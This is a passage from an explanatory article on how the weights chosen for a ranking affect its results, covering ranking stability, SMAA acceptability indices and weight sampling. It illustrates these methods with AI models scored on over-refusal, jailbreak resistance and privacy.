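The result also depends on where the sweep starts. Claude-4.5 again leads at the start when the weights are 0.50 for over-refusal, 0.30 for jailbreak resistance and 0.20 for privacy. As the over-refusal weight rises, with the other two kept in a 3 to 2 ratio, GPT-5 takes the lead at 0.608 and Gemini 3 takes it at 0.678. GPT-4o, the only model to overtake Claude-4.5 in the first set of sweeps, never leads in this one.

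More criteria make the problem worse. With nine criteria, varying one weight at a time covers only nine lines through an eight-dimensional space, and nearly all combinations of weights lie off them. This method is therefore good at showing that a ranking is fragile, since one small change that displaces the top model is enough. It is poor at showing that a ranking is robust, because changing several weights together might displace the top model even when no single change does.

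### The share of weights that gives the published order

A different approach is to ask what part of the whole weight space produces the published ranking. Asudeh and colleagues call this share the ranking's stability:

stability = (size of the region that gives this order)/(size of the whole permitted space)

A stability of 0.2 means that a permitted weight vector chosen at random has a one in five chance of producing exactly the same ranking. Stability is a property of the ranking, so all weight vectors that produce the same ranking have the same stability.

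Defining the region takes fewer comparisons than one might expect. If each model beats the one directly below it, the entire order follows, so a list of n models needs only n − 1 conditions. For the order at equal weights, with o, j and p as the weights on over-refusal, jailbreak resistance and privacy, they are:

- Claude-4.5 above GPT-5: 8.3j + 9.3p > 5.6o
- GPT-5 above GPT-4o: 38.8j > 6.5o + 21.7p
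- GPT-4o above Gemini 3: 26.0p > 18.9j

These three lines and one edge of the triangle enclose a four-sided region that covers 14.7% of the triangle's area. With three criteria, anyone can compute this percentage from the corners of the region.

With more criteria, Asudeh and colleagues draw weight vectors at random and report the fraction that meet the conditions. With N draws and an observed fraction m, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√(m(1 − m)/N), so 10,000 draws would estimate the 14.7% to within 0.7 percentage points. An order with stability S turns up on average once every 1/S draws, so rare orders take longer to find.

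The stability figure depends on how the evaluator samples the weight vectors. Asudeh and colleagues treat each vector as a direction from the origin and sample the directions evenly, by drawing a number from the standard normal distribution for each criterion and dropping any minus signs. Compared with sampling the triangle evenly, this produces more vectors near the centre and fewer near the corners, which raises the stability of the four-model order from 14.7% to 19.6%. Both figures are valid, but they are based on different meanings of "chosen at random", so evaluators need to state which one they used when they report stability.

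Most evaluators would not accept every weight vector in the triangle. Asudeh and colleagues let them define an acceptable region, and stability is then the share of that region that produces the same ranking. The region can be a cone of directions within a chosen angle of the published weights, or a set of inequalities such as "experience must not count for more than aptitude". In one of their examples, a personnel officer believes aptitude should count twice as much as experience and accepts any ratio within 20% of that.

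Evaluators can reasonably describe the same ranking as fragile or solid, depending on which weights they allow. If each criterion must get at least 20% of the weight, the published order of the four models holds in 43% of the allowed region, up from 14.7% of the full triangle, and Claude-4.5 ranks first in 97% of the allowed region.

### Why longer lists look less stable

Adding a model to a leaderboard cannot raise the exact stability of its order. Any weights that produce the new order must also keep the old models in their old order, so the region of weights that produces the new order lies inside the old region. It is usually smaller because the new model adds a boundary with each existing model, and some of these boundaries cut through the old region.

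Adding Grok 4 and GPT-120B to the four models cuts the stability of the equal-weight ranking to 2.1%, a seventh of the earlier figure. The order becomes Claude-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-120B, GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 3. The original four models are unchanged, but Grok 4 and Gemini 3 score 76.63 and 76.60, so a tiny change in the weights swaps fifth and sixth place, and exact stability counts the result as a different ranking.

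Chen and Jagadish show that, with d criteria and n items, the number of rankings produced by different weights can grow in proportion to n to the power 2(d − 1). With three criteria, doubling the number of models can therefore multiply the number of rankings by about 16.

Asudeh and colleagues found this effect in a catalogue of diamonds. With two criteria, the stability of the equal-weight ranking fell from about one in a hundred for 100 diamonds to less than one in a million for 100,000. With three criteria, it was already close to zero for 100 diamonds.

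This makes low stability hard to interpret. Asudeh and colleagues suggest that a small region may be a sign that someone picked the weights to get a particular result, but a long list has a small region whoever picks the weights. The published CSMetrics ranking covers 0.32% of the range of weights, which is about average for its 336 possible orders, and ranks 108th among them in stability. Asudeh and colleagues found 22 different orders even within a narrow region of acceptable weights, with roughly 0.26 to 0.34 of the weight on measured citations.

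The same caution applies to Asudeh and colleagues' sharpest criticism, which is of the FIFA world ranking. That ranking combined four years of results with relative weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For 100 national teams, they looked for the 100 most stable orders under weights very close to FIFA's, and FIFA's own order was not among them. The most stable order put Mexico above Tunisia, reversing their official positions. They argue that such an unstable ranking is a poor basis for seeding the World Cup. With 100 teams and four criteria, though, almost any order would result from only a tiny region of the possible weights. Seeding depends on which teams fall on each side of a few cut-offs, and the stability of the full order doesn't measure that.

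### Giving credit for similar rankings

Chen and Jagadish designed general stability to deal with this problem. Instead of classing each alternative ranking as "same" or "different", they measure its distance from the published one and give partial credit to rankings that are close:

general stability = Σᵣ (share of the space that gives ranking r) × e^(−distance from r to the published ranking)

A ranking identical to the published one has distance 0 and a credit of 1. Credit falls as distance grows, reaching zero at infinite distance. If every other ranking is infinitely far away, the formula reduces to exact stability.

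In their example, two rankings each cover 20% of the acceptable region, so their exact stability is the same. Another 60% of the region gives rankings at distance 1 from the first and distance 4 from the second. The first has a general stability of 0.42, and the second has 0.21. An evaluator who published the first could expect most other weightings to give a similar list.

The distance has to reflect what readers use the ranking for. If they only want the best model, it can be zero whenever the winner is the same and infinite otherwise. General stability then equals the share of weightings that keep the winner. If they care about the whole list, the credit can be the fraction of pairs that keep their published order, which corresponds to a distance of minus the logarithm of that fraction. The two choices, along with exact stability, give very different pictures of the models in the example:

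| What has to stay the same | Four models | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| The exact order | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| The winner | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Pairs of models (average share) | 72.0% | 72.5% |

Adding Grok 4 and GPT-120B cut exact stability to a seventh but barely affected the other measures. The figure for the winner didn't change, because neither model ranks first under any weights.

The gap between exact and general stability is wider for university rankings. Chen and Jagadish took the 30 universities with the highest patent scores in one world ranking, ordered them by eight equally weighted criteria, and drew two million random weight vectors. Only ten draws reproduced the order, an exact stability of 0.000005. General stability was 0.993 under a distance that counts reversed pairs and gives each position half the importance of the one above it. All five leading universities stayed in the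 top five in 69.3% of draws, and at least four did in 98%.

The 0.993 is less reassuring than it looks. Swapping the bottom two items in a list of four gives a distance of 1/64, swapping the top two gives 1/4, and the distance never exceeds 9/8, however long the list. Every ranking therefore gets a credit of at least 0.32, even one that reverses the whole list. The 69.3% is a better guide to whether the same five universities would lead.

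In a second test, Chen and Jagadish made only small changes to equal weights on a list of 500 universities. The top 100 contained exactly the same universities in just 7% of draws, but on average 98.4 of the 100 stayed in it. Small weight changes can therefore matter to a university in 99th place while making little difference to a student choosing among the top 100.

General stability removes one arbitrary feature but requires someone to choose a distance. When Chen and Jagadish computed stability for 420 rankings from seven datasets, the exact version had a rank correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.28 with the three general versions they tried. A publisher who chooses the distance after seeing the results can probably find a flattering one.

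### Searching for stable weights

Publishers could also search for weights that produce a stable ranking. A tool from Asudeh and colleagues lists the possible rankings from most to least stable, so a publisher can stop at one that seems satisfactory. They argue that a stable ranking earns readers' trust and is more likely to be meaningful.

The objection is that this sets the weights by robustness instead of by how much each criterion matters. The most stable order of the four example models is Claude-4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3, GPT-4o, which covers 35.5% of the triangle. A publisher could get it with weights of (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) and advertise a ranking more than twice as stable as the one at equal weights, without asking whether jailbreak resistance deserves 60% of the weight. For CSMetrics, the most stable order comes from a weight of about 0.61 on measured citations, about twice the published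 0.3, which implies a different view of what makes a department good.

Asudeh and colleagues anticipate part of this. They accept that stability can't be the only consideration, since the most stable weights may be unreasonable, and they use their acceptable region to rule such weights out. Chen and Jagadish go further. They treat stability as a measure of how robust a given ranking is and reject it as a goal to maximise, because the most stable ranking need not be the most appropriate one. On this view, the evaluator first justifies the weights on other grounds, then calculates the stability of the resulting ranking.

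That reply is better, but it depends on the evaluator's honesty about the order of events. Readers who have the scores can check part of it by changing one weight, because the published weights may lie near the edge of even a large region. For example, weights of (0.29, 0.42, 0.29) give the same order as (0.20, 0.60, 0.20), with the same 35.5% stability, but lowering the weight on jailbreak resistance from 0.42 to 0.40 swaps Gemini 3 and GPT-4o. A publisher who reports only the 35.5% leaves this out.

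## How does stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis test every weighting at once?

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) takes each model in turn and finds which weights would put it first, whereas evaluators normally choose the weights and then compute which model comes first. SMAA needs neither a published order nor a starting set of weights. It gives results for every model at every rank, while the stability of a ranking is a single number about one published order.

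Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen introduced the method in *SMAA* (1998) for groups of decision makers who do not state their preferences. In *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2007), Tervonen argues that a single exact weight vector is hard to justify because different techniques for asking people about their weights usually produce different answers. He also lists several similar earlier methods, the first being the "comparative hypervolume criterion" that Charnetski proposed in 1973. Planners have since used SMAA to site a harbour and a waste treatment plant and to compare forest plans.

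The 1998 version considered only first place. Lahdelma and Salminen (2001) extended it to all ranks in *SMAA-2*, because considering first place alone can favour extreme options that lack majority support. They call the original "elitistic" and use all ranks to find good compromise candidates. The four models in the worked example include one extreme option and one compromise candidate.

### The indices

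Let Sᵢ(w) be the combined score of model i under the weight vector w. The model's rank is then

rank(i, w) = 1 + the number of models k with Sₖ(w) > Sᵢ(w)

The analyst also needs a distribution f(w) over the weight space, which sets how much each region counts. With no information about preferences, the standard choice is the uniform distribution, which counts regions of equal size equally. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023) stress in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* that all the indices depend on f. An evaluator who can rule out some weights should use a narrower distribution.

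The rank acceptability index is the share of the distribution under which model i takes rank r:

bᵢ(r) = ∫ f(w) dw, over all w with rank(i, w) = r

For three criteria and uniform weights, this is the fraction of the triangle's area in which the model takes that rank. A model's indices add up to 1 across the ranks. If there are no ties, the indices for a rank also add up to 1 across the models.

The central weight vector is the average of the weight vectors that put the model first:

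wᵢ* = (1/bᵢ(1)) × ∫ w f(w) dw, over all w with rank(i, w) = 1

Lahdelma and colleagues describe a model's central weight vector as the typical valuation that leads to choosing that model. Readers can compare it with their own priorities without producing any numbers. A model that never comes first has no central weight vector.

The confidence factor deals with errors in the scores. It is the probability that the model comes first at its own central weights when the scores vary within their margins of error:

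cᵢ = P(Sᵢ(wᵢ*) ≥ Sₖ(wᵢ*) for every other model k)

A low value means that the tests are too imprecise to show that the model wins even with the weights of a typical supporter.

Later users added the pairwise winning index, which Arcidiacono and colleagues credit to Leskinen and co-workers (2006). It is the share of the distribution under which model i beats model k:

p(i, k) = ∫ f(w) dw, over all w with Sᵢ(w) > Sₖ(w)

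If one model dominates another, its index against that model is 1. If their order depends on the weights, each model's index is the share of the weight space in which it ranks above the other.

### Drawing weights and counting ranks

With many criteria, nobody computes these integrals exactly. The analyst estimates them by simulation:

1. Draw a weight vector from the chosen distribution.
2. Draw a score for each model on each criterion from that score's error distribution, or use the published scores if the analysis treats them as exact.
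3. Compute the combined scores and rank the models.
4. Add one to each model's counter for the rank it took, and add one to the winner's counter for each pair. Add the weight vector to a running total for the model that came first.
5. Repeat N times. Divide the rank and pair counters by N, and divide each model's total of weights by the number of times it came first.
6. For the confidence factors, fix the weights at each model's central vector, draw only the scores, and count how often the model wins.

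For step 5, Tervonen's description in words divides the summed weights by all N draws, but his formula correctly divides by the number of draws in which the model ranks first. In the example below, dividing by all N draws would give Claude-4.5 a "central" weight vector that sums to 0.59 instead of 1.

Weights are not uniform if they are drawn by the obvious method, which is to take a random number between 0 and 1 for each criterion and divide each by their sum. This method produces too many vectors near the centre of the triangle. With three criteria, one criterion has more than half the weight in 75% of the triangle's area, but in only 50% of the vectors drawn this way.

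Tervonen gives a correct method. For n criteria, it draws n − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, adds 0 at the start and 1 at the end, and uses the gaps between neighbours as the weights. With three criteria, if the draws are 0.62 and 0.24, the sorted list is 0, 0.24, 0.62, 1 and the weights are 0.24, 0.38 and 0.38. The weights always sum to 1. They are spread evenly over the triangle because every pair of sorted numbers is equally likely and converting the pairs to gaps scales all areas by the same factor. The weights therefore follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1.

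With those weights applied to over-refusal, jailbreak resistance and privacy, in that order, Claude-4.5 scores 87.1, GPT-5 81.7, GPT-4o 76.8 and Gemini 3 74.1. This draw counts as one first place for Claude-4.5, one second place for GPT-5, one third place for GPT-4o and one fourth place for Gemini 3.

Ten thousand draws are usually enough. The indices have the same 95% margin of error as a stability estimate. It is widest for a share of 50%, so it can never exceed

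1.96 × 0.5/√N = 0.98/√N

With N = 10,000, the margin is 0.0098, or just under one percentage point. A margin of exactly one point takes 1.96²/(4 × 0.01²) = 9,604 draws. The formula does not depend on the number of criteria, so a leaderboard with nine criteria needs no more draws than one with three. Tervonen and Lahdelma (2007) worked out the procedure's accuracy and running time in *Implementing stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, and the time grows slowly enough for any problem of practical size. Van Valkenhoef's R package, *Stochastic Multi-Criteria Acceptability Analysis*, computes all the indices and uses 10,000 draws in its examples.

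Small indices have smaller absolute margins but larger relative ones. For an index of 3.4%, 10,000 draws give a margin of about 0.36 points, a tenth of the value. Central weights are harder to estimate for a model that seldom wins, because only its winning draws contribute. Tervonen's formula divides by the first-rank index, so for a model that wins 3.4% of the time, a margin of 0.01 on each weight takes about 280,000 draws in the worst case. If all the winning vectors lie close together, as they do for GPT-5 below, 10,000 draws give a margin of about 0.01.

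### The four models on the triangle

With three criteria and scores treated as exact, the share of weightings that gives a model a particular rank can be calculated as an area instead of estimated by simulation. The figures below are new calculations from Deniz and colleagues' rounded scores, using uniformly distributed weights on over-refusal, jailbreak resistance and privacy.

If the weight on jailbreak resistance is the horizontal coordinate and the weight on privacy is the vertical one, the weight space is a right-angled triangle with a base and height of 1. Gemini 3 comes first in a smaller triangle in the over-refusal corner. The base of this smaller triangle runs along the bottom edge from 0 to 0.246, where Gemini 3 ties with GPT-5. Its top is at a height of 0.138, where Gemini 3, GPT-5 and GPT-4o tie. Gemini 3 therefore comes first in 0.246 × 0.138 = 0.034 of the weight space.

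Claude-4.5 comes first in a four-sided region with these corners:

| Corner | Over-refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie with GPT-5, no weight on privacy | 0.597 | 0.403 | 0 |
| All weight on jailbreak resistance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tie with GPT-4o, no weight on over-refusal | 0 | 0.208 | 0.792 |
| Tie with both GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The standard formula for a polygon's area from its corners gives a share of 0.593. The same method gives 0.034 for GPT-5, and GPT-4o has the remaining 0.339. Repeating the exercise for the other ranks completes the table (rows and columns may miss 100% by 0.1 because of rounding):

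| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 59.3% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 11.2% | 15.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 51.9% | 41.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 3.4% | 10.5% | 39.8% | 46.3% |

SMAA also shows how rare the winning weights are for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which the one-at-a-time sweeps missed.

GPT-4o's value in the first column is ten times GPT-5's, but comparing the two models requires the other columns too. GPT-4o is either first or last under 73% of weightings, because it has the best privacy score of the four and by far the worst jailbreak score. GPT-5 is second or third under 93% and hardly ever last, which makes it the compromise candidate that Lahdelma and Salminen had in mind. An analysis of first places alone would miss it. Tervonen suggests treating a model as inefficient when its first-rank index is near zero, for example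 below 5%. Applied strictly, this cut-off would exclude GPT-5, which is sensible for someone choosing a single model for a known use but less so for someone who needs a model that many different users can accept.

The central weight vectors show who would choose each model:

| Model | Over-refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 0.240 | 0.483 | 0.276 |
| GPT-4o | 0.416 | 0.096 | 0.488 |
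| GPT-5 | 0.657 | 0.275 | 0.068 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.809 | 0.145 | 0.046 |

A typical supporter of Claude-4.5 puts about half the weight on jailbreak resistance, while a typical supporter of GPT-4o divides nearly all of it between privacy and answering harmless requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 suit people who care mostly about answering harmless requests and very little about privacy. GPT-5's supporters care more about jailbreak resistance than Gemini 3's do.

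At its central weights, GPT-4o leads Claude-4.5 by 6.6 points, but at the nearest weights where the winner changes, the two models only tie.

For a weighted sum with exact scores, a model always comes first at its own central weights, because the region where it wins is convex. Other scoring rules do not guarantee this. Tervonen notes that in SMAA-3, a variant with a non-linear rule, the central weights can lie outside the region where the option wins, and the analyst then has to use the closest weights at which it does win.

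The pairwise winning indices give a third view of the same triangle. Each cell is the share of weightings under which the model on the left beats the model at the top:

| | Claude-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | – | 84.9% | 63.0% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | – | 54.9% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 45.1% | – | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 14.1% | 14.8% | 42.1% | – |

GPT-5 beats Claude-4.5 under 15.1% of weightings but comes first under only 3.4%. Under most of the weightings where GPT-5 beats Claude-4.5, GPT-4o or Gemini 3 beats GPT-5. GPT-5 also beats GPT-4o slightly more often than it loses, which does not appear in the first-rank indices.

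### Adding errors in the scores

So far we have treated the scores as exact, so every confidence factor equals 1. Real scores are uncertain because they come from a limited number of prompts. Deniz and colleagues measure over-refusal by averaging the results of four tests, which have 350, 1,319, 450 and 971 prompts. If GPT-5 had the same success rate on each test and every answer were independent, its average of 87.9 would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The privacy tests have 196 to 600 items each, so those scores are less certain.

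As an illustration, suppose that every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. At GPT-5's central weights, GPT-5 scores 87.28, Claude-4.5 86.51 and Gemini 3 85.79. The error in a model's combined score has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

√(0.657² + 0.275² + 0.068²) = 0.716

The gap between two models contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is 0.716 × √2 = 1.01. GPT-5's lead of 0.77 over Claude-4.5 is smaller than that, and GPT-5 stays ahead in about 78% of cases. When Gemini 3 can also overtake it, GPT-5 comes first in about 75%. The confidence factor is about 0.89 for Gemini 3 and almost 1 for Claude-4.5 and GPT-4o, which lead by more than five points at their central weights.

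GPT-5 therefore has a one in four chance of not ranking first, even with weights that favor it. In such cases, Tervonen advises collecting more accurate data if the option looks attractive, and otherwise not choosing it.

Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, because the models answer the same prompts and an unusually hard set probably lowers all their scores together. If so, the gaps between models vary less than the calculation assumes, and GPT-5's true confidence factor is higher than 0.75. An analyst can allow for this by drawing all the scores from one joint distribution. Tervonen describes a study that did this to compare ten possible lift configurations for a 20-storey building on six criteria. The performance figures came from a traffic simulator, and their errors were strongly correlated, at 0.8 or more. After 100,000 draws, the researchers used the confidence factors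 to rule out half of the configurations. They used the rank acceptability indices to identify four good choices and recommended one as a compromise.

### What a share of 59% means

Claude-4.5's 59.3% is the share of weightings under which it ranks first. It is also the probability that Claude-4.5 is the best model for a user, but only if that user's weights are drawn at random from the triangle. There is no such uncertainty for a user who has settled on weights. On these scores, a user with weights of (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) should choose Claude-4.5, and a user with weights of (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) should choose GPT-4o.

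Claude-4.5's index of 59.3% also does not predict the share of users who would prefer it, because real users' weights are not spread evenly over the triangle. If most users worked with customer records and gave jailbreak resistance a tenth of the weight, most would prefer GPT-4o, but Claude-4.5's index would still be 59.3% because it is calculated from uniformly distributed weights.

The index also does not measure the size of a lead, since a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20. It is therefore useful to report the average combined score as well. Because the weighted sum is linear, a model's average score over uniformly distributed weights equals its score at equal weights. GPT-5 averages 82.50 and GPT-4o 78.97, although GPT-4o comes first ten times as often.

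The most serious difficulty is that "uniform" depends on the scales. Rescaling each criterion to run from 0 to 1 across the four models changes the first-rank indices, just as rescaling changes break-even weights:

| Model | First place, original scores | First place, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 59.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 3.4% | 9.7% |

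Claude-4.5 and GPT-4o have almost exactly swapped places. At equal weights, rescaling makes a point of over-refusal count nearly four times as much as a point of jailbreak resistance. An analyst who draws weights at random avoids choosing a weight vector, but the choice of scales still determines how much a point on each measure counts in a typical draw.

Tervonen warns against arbitrary scaling for this reason. He adds that if the scales run from the worst to the best option on the list, a new option can change the end points and therefore all the indices. The evaluator has to state what a weight means before drawing any. The original scores are right if a weight is the value of one percentage point, and the rescaled scores are right if it is the value of moving from the worst model on the list to the best. Raw percentages seem the safer default for a leaderboard that keeps adding models,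 because a new model cannot change what a point means.

### Turning the indices back into one ranking

A leaderboard needs a single order, but Vetschera (2017) points out in *Deriving rankings from incomplete preference information* that SMAA does not directly supply one. He notes that analysts typically pick one representative weight vector, sometimes by averaging, and rank with that. If the weights are drawn uniformly, the average vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so an analyst who averages 10,000 sampled vectors ends up ranking the models with equal weights.

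Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, use two methods that work from the rank acceptability indices instead. One is the expected rank, the average position of a model over all the weightings:

ER(i) = 1 × bᵢ(1) + 2 × bᵢ(2) + … + m × bᵢ(m)

where m is the number of models. The lowest value comes first. Claude-4.5 has an expected rank of 1.66, GPT-5 of 2.45, GPT-4o of 2.60 and Gemini 3 of 3.29.

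The other method, Vetschera's maximum acceptability ranking, gives each model a different place and chooses the order with the highest average rank acceptability index, using each model's index for its assigned place. Four models have only 24 possible orders. The best is Claude-4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3, GPT-4o, with an average of (59.3 + 51.9 + 39.8 + 39.0)/4 = 47.5%, compared with 43.3% for the expected-rank order. For longer lists, a standard optimisation routine finds the best order without trying them all.

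GPT-4o is therefore second by first-rank index, third by expected rank and fourth by maximum acceptability, all from one table of indices.

Expected rank doesn't show how much a model's rank varies across weightings. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ by only 0.15 of a place in expected rank, even though one stays in the middle and the other swings between top and bottom.

A model's expected rank also depends on which other models are on the list. It equals 1 plus the sum of the shares of weightings under which each rival beats the model, so a new rival can worsen one model's expected rank more than another's. Deniz and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It scored 91.5 for over-refusal, 51.8 for jailbreak resistance and 84.7 for privacy, a profile much like GPT-4o's but mostly a little weaker. GPT-4o beats it under 99% of weightings, and GPT-5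 beats it under 65%. If DeepSeek-R1 joins the list, GPT-5's expected rank worsens from 2.45 to 2.79, while GPT-4o's barely moves, from 2.60 to 2.61. This puts GPT-4o above GPT-5, although neither model's scores have changed and GPT-5 still beats GPT-4o under 54.9% of weightings. With any fixed set of weights, adding a model could not reverse the order of two others.

Maximum acceptability ignores the distance between ranks. For a model that usually comes second, a weighting that puts it third counts no more in its favour than one that puts it last. The method can also contradict head-to-head results. It puts Gemini 3 third, above GPT-4o, because Gemini 3 often comes third and GPT-4o seldom does, yet GPT-4o beats Gemini 3 under 57.9% of weightings. The method gives no score for each place, so readers cannot see which adjacent models were nearly tied.

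The first-rank indices and central weights are more useful than either summary to a reader choosing one model. If a full ranking is needed, expected rank seems the better choice because anyone can check it from the pairwise table. But the publisher should print the rank acceptability indices beside it so that readers don't mistake a model like GPT-4o for an average one.

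## Which weightings should count as plausible?

Claude-4.5's first-rank index is 59.3% if every point of the triangle counts equally. Under other defensible assumptions, the same scores give an index as low as 14% or as high as 100%. The main weakness of weight tests is that the evaluator still has to choose which weights to test, even though the tests are meant to stop a ranking from depending on the evaluator's choice of weights.

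The calculations below again use the four models and their scores from Deniz and colleagues on over-refusal, jailbreak resistance and privacy.

### How tightly the weights cluster

Analysts usually draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution. Its density at a weight vector is proportional to

w₁^(α₁ − 1) × w₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × wₙ^(αₙ − 1)

If all the parameters equal the same number α, every criterion has an average weight of 1/n, and α determines how far a typical draw is from that average. At α = 1, the exponents are zero, so the density is uniform. Above 1, the draws cluster near equal weights. Well below 1, most draws give nearly all the weight to one criterion.

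| α | Draws that give one criterion more than half the weight | Claude-4.5 ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 38% |
| 1 | 75% | 59% |
| 10 | 9% | 94% |

*BenchScope*, a study of overlap among AI benchmarks, used the same three values of α. The index for Claude-4.5 approaches 100% as α grows, because Claude-4.5 wins at equal weights, and approaches 33% as α shrinks towards zero, because it has the best score on only one of the three criteria.

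A large α therefore tests only whether the ranking survives small departures from equal weights, which is the wrong test if the published weights are unequal. In a doctoral thesis on drug decisions, Saint-Hilary (2018) instead sets each parameter to c × w⁰ₖ, where w⁰ₖ is the decision maker's best guess at the weight of criterion k and c is their confidence in the guesses. For any c, each weight has mean w⁰ₖ and variance w⁰ₖ(1 − w⁰ₖ)/(c + 1).

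In this notation, drawing weights uniformly over n criteria means equal best guesses and c = n. Saint-Hilary tried several values of c on a trial comparing two antidepressants, fluoxetine and venlafaxine, with a placebo on four criteria. With equal best guesses, the placebo came first in 66% of simulations at c = 1 and in 72% at c = 4, the uniform case. She concludes that uniform weights already express some confidence that the criteria matter equally. She also admits that nobody knows how to translate a person's confidence into a value of c, and suggests discussing results for a range of values with the decision makers.

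### What happens when a criterion is split

Uniform sampling treats all criteria alike, so the result depends on how many criteria each concern has been divided into. Over-refusal is one of nine criteria in *aiXamine*, so in uniform draws it averages one ninth of the weight. The chance that it gets more than half is

(1 − 0.5)⁸ = 0.0039

or about 0.4%. The exponent is 8 because the weight space has eight dimensions, and the part of it where one weight exceeds 0.5 is a copy of the whole at half the size. With two criteria the same chance is 50%. Someone who thinks that answering harmless requests matters more than everything else combined is therefore almost absent from the nine-criterion test.

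Splitting one criterion into several can change the share of weightings in which a model is ahead, even when the split adds no information about the models. When over-refusal and jailbreak resistance are the only criteria, GPT-5 is ahead of Claude-4.5 in 40% of weightings, those with more than 0.597 on over-refusal. If the evaluator lists jailbreak resistance as two criteria, and each model's score is the same on both, GPT-5 is ahead in 0.403² = 16% of weightings. With three jailbreak criteria, the number of jailbreak tests in *aiXamine*, the share is 0.403³ = 6.5%.

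Duplicating a criterion does not affect Foster and colleagues' robustness measure, because they divide the criterion's original weight between the copies. Uniform sampling gives each copy a full share, which leaves less weight for the other criteria.

Saint-Hilary's trial has the same imbalance. One criterion measures benefit (the share of patients who respond to treatment) and three measure side effects (nausea, insomnia and anxiety). Drawing the weights uniformly gives side effects three quarters of the weight on average, which favours the placebo because it causes the fewest side effects. With the thesis's median estimates, equal weights on the four criteria give the placebo 0.78, fluoxetine 0.75 and venlafaxine 0.70. If the benefit gets half the weight and the side effects share the other half, the scores are 0.645, 0.652 and 0.643, so the placebo's clear lead came from the number of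 side effects on the list.

Repeated entries also distort ordinary averages. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) added four copies of each of eight benchmarks to a collection and ranked the models again. With equal weights, models moved by 5.9 places on average, and one moved by 127. When every stage of the method used weights based on which entries were copies, no model moved. Real sub-criteria are harder to handle, because two jailbreak tests can overlap without being copies.

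### Drawing the main split first

If the weights are sampled in two stages, adding safety tests divides safety's share of the total further without reducing helpfulness's share. The evaluator first draws helpfulness's share, h, uniformly between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − h for safety. A second uniform draw divides the safety share among the safety criteria. If h is 0.4 and the second draw splits safety 70 to 30 between jailbreak resistance and privacy, the weights are 0.40 for helpfulness, 0.42 for jailbreak resistance and 0.18 for privacy.

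| Model | First place, uniform over the triangle | First place, two-stage draw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 59.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 3.4% | 11.9% |

Claude-4.5 loses its lead over GPT-4o because the average weight on over-refusal rises from a third to a half. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 both score 94.4 on over-refusal, compared with 82.3 for Claude-4.5.

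Two-stage sampling does not make the test neutral, because someone has to decide which criteria belong together. Deniz and colleagues sort their nine into three families and put over-refusal in "Safety & Reliability", alongside hallucination, code security and safety alignment. If weight is split equally on average between families and between the criteria within each, over-refusal averages one twelfth of the total, even less than in the uniform draw. Privacy correlates only weakly with most of the other criteria in their data (0.13 on average, ignoring sign), which is a reason to treat it as a separate concern. If helpfulness, jailbreak resistance and privacy are treated as three separate concerns, the uniform triangle is the right draw, and Claude-4.5 returns to 59%.

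The evaluator should group criteria by what readers would trade off against each other, and correlations are only a partial guide to that. For a leaderboard that claims to balance safety against helpfulness, the two-stage draw seems like the better default because it gives the two sides equal weight on average, regardless of how many tests each contains.

### Ways to narrow the set

The simplest restriction is a range for each weight. Requiring every criterion to have at least 0.2 of the weight leaves a smaller triangle with corners at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Claude-4.5 ranks first everywhere in it except for a thin strip where jailbreak resistance has barely more than the minimum. Its share is 97%, as before, but the exact minimum matters a good deal:

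| Minimum weight on each criterion | Claude-4.5 ranks first |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| 0.05 | 64% |
| 0.10 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 97% |
| 0.21 | 100% |

Setting the same minimum weight for every criterion shrinks the triangle of allowed weightings towards its centre, where the weights are equal, so it always favours the model that wins at equal weights. Here a minimum of 0.2 nearly determines the winner, although requiring every criterion to count for something can look like a modest condition.

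People who can't give numbers can often say which criterion matters most. Each of the six possible orders of importance covers one sixth of the triangle:

| Order of importance | Claude-4.5 ranks first |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance first, the others in either order | 100% |
| Privacy, jailbreak resistance, over-refusal | 74% |
| Over-refusal, jailbreak resistance, privacy | 53% |
| Over-refusal, privacy, jailbreak resistance | 15% |
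| Privacy, over-refusal, jailbreak resistance | 14% |

GPT-4o ranks first under all the remaining weightings in the last two rows. An order of importance is more specific than it sounds, because weightings drawn uniformly from those that respect it average 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, from most to least important. Those averages would not reflect the view of someone who considers over-refusal only slightly more important than privacy.

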